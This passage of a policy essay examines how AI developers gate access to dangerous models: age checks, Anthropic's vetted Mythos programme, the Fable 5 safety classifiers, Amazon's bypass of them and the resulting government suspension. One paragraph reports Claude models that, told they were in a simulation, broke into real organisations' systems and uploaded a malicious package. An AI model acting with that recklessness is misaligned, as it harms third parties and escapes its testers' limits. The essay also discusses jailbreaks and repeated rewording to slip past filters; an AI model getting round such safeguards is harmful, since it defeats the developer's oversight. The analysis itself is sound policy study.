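Other countries have gone further. Italy's data-protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly because it had no age check. According to ConsolePCGaming, OpenAI now gives Italian users 60 days to verify their ages once it asks them, and those who don't lose some features. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI companion services to check users' ages before offering sexually explicit material.

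### Privacy and free speech

Age checks require people to reveal personal information. Biometric Update criticises OpenAI for describing the selfie check as fast and simple without plainly labelling it as biometric. OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or ID and that Persona soon deletes them. That limits the damage a leak could do, but users still have to trust Persona, a company they did not choose.

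Age prediction intrudes differently, by analysing what people talk about and when. An adult who dislikes this can stop it only by verifying their age, which means giving up another kind of privacy. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged the conflict and put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom. Having a parent set the age on the device is less intrusive than either method, but it depends on the parent's honesty and attention.

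Critics also object that age checks restrict speech. Adults who lack ID or do not want to show it lose access to lawful material, and a cautious filter may keep teenagers from useful information about sex or health. The evidence on the second point is fairly reassuring, since Common Sense Media found ChatGPT's advice to teenagers on puberty and coming out generally appropriate for their age.

The First Amendment restricts governments rather than companies, so OpenAI may limit its own product. A law requiring it to do so is more open to a First Amendment challenge. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages, which would help a state defend an age check for something like adult mode. In 2011 the court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. A law that keeps minors from AI companions altogether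 looks more like the California ban, because most of what a companion writes is not sexual. Its defenders could argue that a chatbot's output is not speech, a question Judge Conway left open in the Garcia case.

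## Claude Mythos Preview and access for vetted users

Unlike an age gate, which protects would-be users, vetting keeps a product away from people who might use it to hurt others. Anthropic relied on vetting in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but did not offer it to the public. The general-purpose model had turned out to be exceptionally good at breaking into software. Only about 50 organisations could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

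### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic explained in the model's system card that the abilities that made it valuable to defenders could also speed up attacks if everyone had them. The company had not trained the model specifically to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made it better at repairing flaws. Moonshot's later experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that removing security material from the training would have removed only part of the skill.

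Filtering was not ready either. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, describes a plan to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model first. In late May the company still believed that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Mythos Preview. It had therefore accepted that neither training nor filters could isolate the harm for the time being, but it thought it could do so by choosing who used the model.

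Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had led to the extra protections on Claude Opus 4, did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview, and the system card rates the catastrophic risks the policy covers as low. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares the decision to withhold it with OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 in 2019, the only earlier case he knew of in which a developer at first kept a model from the public entirely. Anthropic had a collection of working attacks as evidence, while OpenAI had acted on a general worry about what fluent text might do.

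### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could take advantage of, and an exploit is the input or code that does so. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Another copy of the model then judged whether the reported vulnerability was real and important.

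The method found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the developer Willison (2026) found the fix in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

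The larger change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5 in severity. Opus 4.6's highest grade was a single 3, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully updated programs. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

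This last result matters most for the release decision, because experts could already write exploits and a model that only helped them would have added less risk. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into partial exploits and combine those into a complete attack.

### How large the advance was

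Anthropic had an interest in a dramatic story, and some sceptics suspected it of exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests and that its general release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence and combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

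Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false positives and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

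The marginal risk of releasing Mythos Preview was therefore mostly in exploit writing, while defenders could get a good part of the benefit from models already on sale. That supports restricting exploit writing more tightly than searches for vulnerabilities. Withholding the model could gain roughly seven months, the time other developers on the old trend would need to catch up. About seven months after Anthropic's announcement, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a newer Mythos model on three simulated networks.

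### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

The launch partners included the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In return, partners were to share what they learned, as far as they could.

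By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of that date reports. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the numbers shrank at each step between finding a flaw and repairing it:

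| High or critical flaws in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew that 97 of them, about 6 percent, had been repaired, according to the public dashboard quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because a few maintainers asked to receive them directly.

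The model's severity ratings were also too high. Of the flaws that people checked and confirmed as real, nearly a third were not of high or critical severity. VulnCheck, a security company, adds that a maintainer has to ask whether an attacker could reach the flawed part of the program.

These figures come from only six weeks after the launch, and maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also missed some repairs that maintainers did not announce. But some volunteers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws. A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they finish repairs during it, and open-source projects were short of people rather than access to the model.

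### From 50 partners to three tiers

On June 2 Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

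Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic had a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security professionals its weaker models with fewer blocks. On October 6 it combined the two schemes into three tiers that cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Permitted work | Applicants | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
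| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Writing exploits, authorised practice attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Practice attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must also provide evidence of its members' skill and of a serious security programme, for example a recognised certificate. It must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Glasswing members moved to the Specialized tier, where Anthropic reviews new applicants together with the US government.

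Some checks rely on the applicant's own declaration, for example that it runs background checks on its staff. Anthropic's software enforces other rules automatically, so a customer that exceeds its user limit loses access everywhere until it is back under the limit. Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and interference in elections, and the filters on dangerous biology stay on.

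Anthropic monitors use because it cannot repeat a simple test every month the way the isotretinoin programme does. By default it keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days, and people review those that an automated system flags. This addresses part of the dual-use problem, because Anthropic now knows who sent a request and can look at a series of requests together. But some organisations have an exemption that lets them use Anthropic's programme with no data kept. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data on their own systems while automated monitoring continues.

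In August, Anthropic also introduced a way for people to benefit from Mythos 5 without direct access to it. Customers of its Claude Security product can have the model scan their own code, but they receive only a list of flaws and suggested repairs and cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access. It probably is, although a description of an unrepaired flaw is still useful to an attacker, particularly if the flaw is in open-source code, which anybody can copy.

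Anthropic also worked with the US government to develop an access programme for Mythos 5.1's biology skills, and scientists can now apply for the newest version through the Life Sciences Verification Program. *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. By December 2026, vetting therefore determined which safeguards applied to a user, and no longer whether the user could access the underlying model.

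### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February, before Mythos Preview. The company made GPT-5.5 generally available and offered vetted defenders the same model with fewer restrictions. In May it added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 with trusted access remained the main option for most defensive work, including code review and malware analysis. The permissive version came with stronger verification and account controls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows*.

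According to its help page, OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, intended use, risk, and potential to strengthen cybersecurity as a whole. It is wary of giving its cyber models to customers whose use it cannot see, such as those who keep no data. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower and admits only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company.

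Anthropic and OpenAI started from different positions but arrived at similar approaches. Anthropic first withheld the whole model and later gave the public a filtered version, while OpenAI started with a filtered public model and added tiers above it. OpenAI had criticised Anthropic for restricting Mythos, but on April 30 it limited its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026). The same article describes a security researcher whom Claude's filters blocked one morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. Approval within hours spares honest researchers a long wait, but it probably rests mostly on identity and reputation.

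### Payment as a gate

Mowshowitz warned of what would happen if Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to "anyone with a credit card". A few months earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had used payment as a safeguard. Around the new year, users of the social network X were asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and sometimes children in photographs. On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers.

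The British prime minister's office complained that the change merely made creating unlawful images a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. Within a week X announced that it would stop everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The European Commission also opened an investigation later that month.

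Requiring a payment card makes users somewhat easier to trace and deters people who are only mildly curious. It does not show that a user is qualified or has a good reason for access, and the developer earns money from the people it admits. Anthropic's cyber programme also requires a paid plan, but paying is not enough to get in.

Grok's harm was also easier to isolate. Few people have a legitimate need to edit a photograph to undress a stranger, so xAI could block that use for everyone and lose very little. But if a model refused to write exploits for anyone, the people who test hospitals' and banks' defences would lose a tool they need.

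### Who gets in, and who decides

One commenter in a forum discussion of *Project Glasswing* objected that the benefits were going to "existing industry heavyweights" and wanted Anthropic to release the model to everyone. There is a good argument for the choice of partners, because fixing a flaw in Windows, Firefox or Linux protects millions of people who never use the model. That argument is less convincing for a small software company whose larger rival could check its own products with Mythos Preview months earlier.

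Many defenders were also left out. In June, when Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The October tiers opened the programme to individuals and gave small testing firms without the usual accreditations another way to qualify. The price also fell, from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. A small hospital with no security staff still has little use for direct access, and would gain more from products that return finished repairs.

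Defenders outside the US depend on both Anthropic and the US government for access. When evaluating an applicant, Anthropic considers whether the advanced abilities might be diverted and whether a government might compel access, according to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page. These concerns are sensible, but they can exclude an honest company because of the country it operates in. The US government helps review the top tier. After it suspended access to Mythos 5 in the summer, Anthropic first restored the model only to a set of US organisations.

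The selection is also in the hands of a private company. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days but cannot appeal to an outside body. Its launch announcement suggested that an independent organisation might eventually run such large security projects. Until one does, Anthropic chooses which companies get a valuable tool while selling other products to the same companies. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project, and adds that this makes the model much more attractive to thieves.

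Wider access excludes fewer capable defenders but makes theft and misuse of accounts more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that somebody steals or misuses one account in 10,000 each year. With 5,000 accounts, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 39 percent. With 500,000 accounts, there would be about 50 cases a year. That may be tolerable for a model that helps to confirm flaws, since the developer can cut off an account once it notices the misuse, but it is harder to accept for a model that could help start an epidemic. Tighter limits therefore make sense for the most dangerous tier, even though they exclude some capable defenders.

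### Use inside the company

Anthropic's staff had started using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the public heard about it. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage its internal systems.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this internal use is the more dangerous stage. A developer uses its newest model to help build the next one. If the newest model has harmful goals, or serves only a few people at the company, it may pass this on to a far more capable successor, and by the time the public gets that successor it may be too late to intervene. Keeping models from the public also leaves governments and outside researchers with an outdated idea of what AI can do, and concentrates power in the companies. The author tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the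 developer also slows development and internal use, and thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public release lets rivals use the model to speed up their own AI research. It also accepts that the case for caution may be stronger for biology than for hacking, because attackers may have a larger advantage in biology.

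I think the essay makes a good case for outside scrutiny but a weaker one for general release. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, the first it had issued for a model it was not selling. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found it a step up from earlier ones. AI Futures Notes argues that giving access to a few partners misses most of the benefits of a public release, including wide public awareness. That may be true of awareness, but researchers looking for harmful goals in a model need time, data and access to its inner workings, and an ordinary subscription would give them little of that.

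A model can do harm before its public release. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

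Vetting customers could not have prevented these break-ins, because no customer was involved. An earlier public release would not have prevented them either. A developer has to test a model's hacking skills before it can decide who should have it, so these companies needed test environments that were cut off from the internet, and someone to confirm that they were before each test.

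## Claude Fable 5, released behind filters and suspended by order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, after deciding that its safeguards were now strong enough for a model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, it switched the model off for everyone because the US government had heard of a way past the filters and restricted foreign access.

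### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters, to the vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Everyone else got Fable 5, which runs behind safeguard classifiers.

The classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival. When a classifier detects one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice of the switch. A biology student whose question is flagged by mistake therefore still gets an answer, which does less harm than a refusal would. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95 percent of early sessions involved no switch. The rate for a particular user could be very different, since a biologist might trigger a switch in most sessions and a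 novelist in none.

In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Another outside tester sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic expected people to find jailbreaks eventually. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect an attack before it spread, and it began keeping conversations for 30 days for the same reason.

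Under one safeguard, Anthropic weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about building advanced AI without telling users. In the system card, quoted by Willison (2026), the company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Developers were furious, and Anthropic soon replaced the hidden limit with the usual visible one, according to *Behold Mythos!*. They had good reason to object, even apart from the suspicion that Anthropic was hindering competitors. A programmer who doesn't know that a filter has interfered can't report the mistake or take the question elsewhere, and may trust a bad answer.

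### How the safety margin works

After the model's return in July, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort requests about cybersecurity:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers were meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, practice attacks on a client's network | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
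| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The high-risk category contains the truly dual-use requests. No classifier can separate the harmful ones from the legitimate ones by their text alone, so Fable 5's public users lost access to the whole category.

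Anthropic would prefer to allow most requests in the low-risk category, but it blocks a large share of them as a "safety margin". Some dangerous requests will always look a little safer to a classifier than they are, and Anthropic catches more of these by blocking any request that doesn't look very clearly safe.

The margin also protects against some jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker finds a phrasing that makes any request look slightly more innocent to the classifier. With a wide margin, this releases only answers that were probably harmless anyway, whereas with no margin it would release dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets past the margin and unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

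Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It knew this would frustrate people, but accepted the false positives so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

### The arithmetic of a stricter filter

A small example gives an idea of the price. **All its figures are invented.** A model receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. The developer can choose between two filters:

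| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Share of harmless requests wrongly blocked | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 100,000 | about 500,000 |

The stricter filter stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 400,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 44,000 for each extra harmful request it stops. It blocks those harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. If they didn't, the developer could catch all 1,000 harmful requests and block almost nothing else.

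Whether that is too much depends on what a missed request would do. If each wrong block wastes 50 cents of somebody's time, stopping the nine extra requests costs about $200,000, or $22,000 each. That is worth paying if each request would have helped someone shut down a hospital, but not if the person could have got the same answer from another chatbot. So the developer cannot choose between the filters without estimating the marginal risk.

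The example understates one advantage of the stricter filter, because attackers try again. If someone rewords a harmful request 100 times, and each attempt has an independent chance, at least one gets past the looser filter about 63 percent of the time and past the stricter one about 10 percent of the time. However, a hundred blocked attempts from one account are easy to notice if someone is monitoring blocked requests. Monitoring them is hard, since at least 99 of every 100 blocked requests in the example are harmless.

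### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday, June 11, according to media accounts compiled in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

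Officials and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued by telephone the next day. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under its terms, Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

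Commerce had restricted access by nationality, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available. Age gates have a similar problem, although a developer can at least guess a user's age from what they write.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter, but he cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Officials, several of them anonymous, later gave fuller explanations, which do not all match.

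On the day of the order, an official told Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken the model had alarmed the administration, which had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks.

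David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, gave a similar account under his own name the next day. He wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted reluctantly. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his main point: a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

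*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business) reports the most serious technical claim, which came from administration officials. They said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable 5 users the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said there was also a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this suspicion with it.

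In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the same department, had done the government's technical assessments. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said the rules did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

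The best of these reasons is the wish to strengthen the government's own systems first. It would have made the order a temporary precaution with a purpose and a natural end, much as the European Commission recommends. But Lutnick imposed the order "until further notice", and nobody has shown publicly that the systems were any stronger when he lifted it 18 days later. The bypass of Fable 5's filters doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity filters to bypass. A worry about foreign access in general would explain why it covered both.

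### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the demonstration the company saw revealed only a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. At that point the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

Anthropic later tested other models and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers no capability that wasn't already available, and its marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. According to Anthropic,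 CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also objected more broadly that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. That is a fair criticism of a rule that allows no bypasses, because nobody has built a filter that would satisfy it. Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4 allowed for a public universal jailbreak on up to one day in five. The administration, however, described a narrower rule. Nolan cites an official who said that other models on the market had not reached Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before its release. Such a rule would delay only the most capable new models.

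The two sides also disagree about their phone calls, and no public record settles the dispute. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

The outcome of the dispute fits Anthropic's description of the bypass somewhat better than the claim that it exposed the model's full hacking abilities. The government let Fable 5 return after Anthropic trained a classifier against the technique in Amazon's report, which would be a rather limited fix for a bypass that exposed all of those abilities. However, officials may have had evidence they did not publish, and they also obtained other commitments.

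Some observers thought that Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, cites the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect some government to believe it. His argument has some merit. In April Anthropic had said it was withholding Mythos Preview because its abilities were dangerous, and in June only the filters kept the public from using those abilities. An official who believed the April warning had reason to take any hole in the filters seriously.

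Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. It is also debatable whether Anthropic exports anything by answering a user's question, since the user never receives Fable 5's weights or code. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. A company sued over the order on June 23, a week before the controls ended.

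### Terms of the return

On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 under it, according to Mayer Brown (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government thus allowed the version with fewer safeguards back before the filtered one, because it knew who the users would be.

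Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, he noted that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

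Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. That rate covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block others. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that the bypass had released nothing dangerous, the stricter filter inconvenienced programmers and prevented almost no harm, although adding it did restore their access to the model.

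### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, do as well | The answers speed up even experts considerably |
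| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon an attack might follow. The scores add up to a level from 0, "informational", to 4, "critical", and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at level 0. Assessors may raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, when several jailbreaks are worse in combination.

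Anthropic illustrates the first point with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

This scale is a more useful standard than asking whether a filter leaks, because every filter does. Under it, leakage is tolerable as long as it gives attackers little they could not get elsewhere, and becomes less tolerable as it gets broader and easier to use. Amazon's finding would have rated level 0 on Anthropic's account and a high level on the account that officials gave Fox Business. The scale is not enough to settle which account is true, but that depends on whether other public models can do the same tasks. Both sides could have checked this before anyone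 switched a model off.

The scale's main weakness is its moving baseline. As rivals release stronger models, the same dangerous answer earns a lower score, which is the "boiling frog" problem that GovAI described. The scale also doesn't specify what should follow from a score. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary fixes in place as soon as it confirms the severity. A government would also want to know at what level the developer should withdraw the model while it works on the fix. The companies drafting the scale also have a reason to prefer a lenient one, because they sell or host the models it would apply to.

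### What users lost

The suspension made Fable 5 unavailable for almost three weeks. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use Opus 4.8, so they lost only the advantages Fable 5 had over it. The suspension was harder on companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to find and reroute every tool that might call the model, and warned that a substitute might need new checks before they could rely on it. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

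Complaints continued after the model returned. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model would not answer basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code.

The restriction on biology dated from the launch, when Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why a finer filter is hard to build. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Someone who wants to do harm can describe the same work in the same words. The alternative to the crude filter was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months until a better filter was ready.

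The filtered release was a good trade for most users, but it came close to withholding the model from biologists, who needed the part that Anthropic did not release.

On August 7 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one retrained on rules it had rewritten and consulted experts about. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. People could now ask Fable 5 about their laboratory results or biology homework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model was still of little use for professional research or drug development.

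Most of the early blocks, then, came from haste, since a few weeks of work separated homework from weapons research quite well. The work that is still blocked has harmless and harmful versions that look alike, and Anthropic has turned to vetting for it. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but the 85 percent figure doesn't show how many more it misses than the old one did, and Anthropic did not publish that number.

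Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity filters in the next version, Fable 5.1. Users of its programming tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of this reduction came from a policy change rather than better detection, because Anthropic now lets the public use the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. It had concluded that searching for flaws helps defenders more than attackers, as security researchers have long held.

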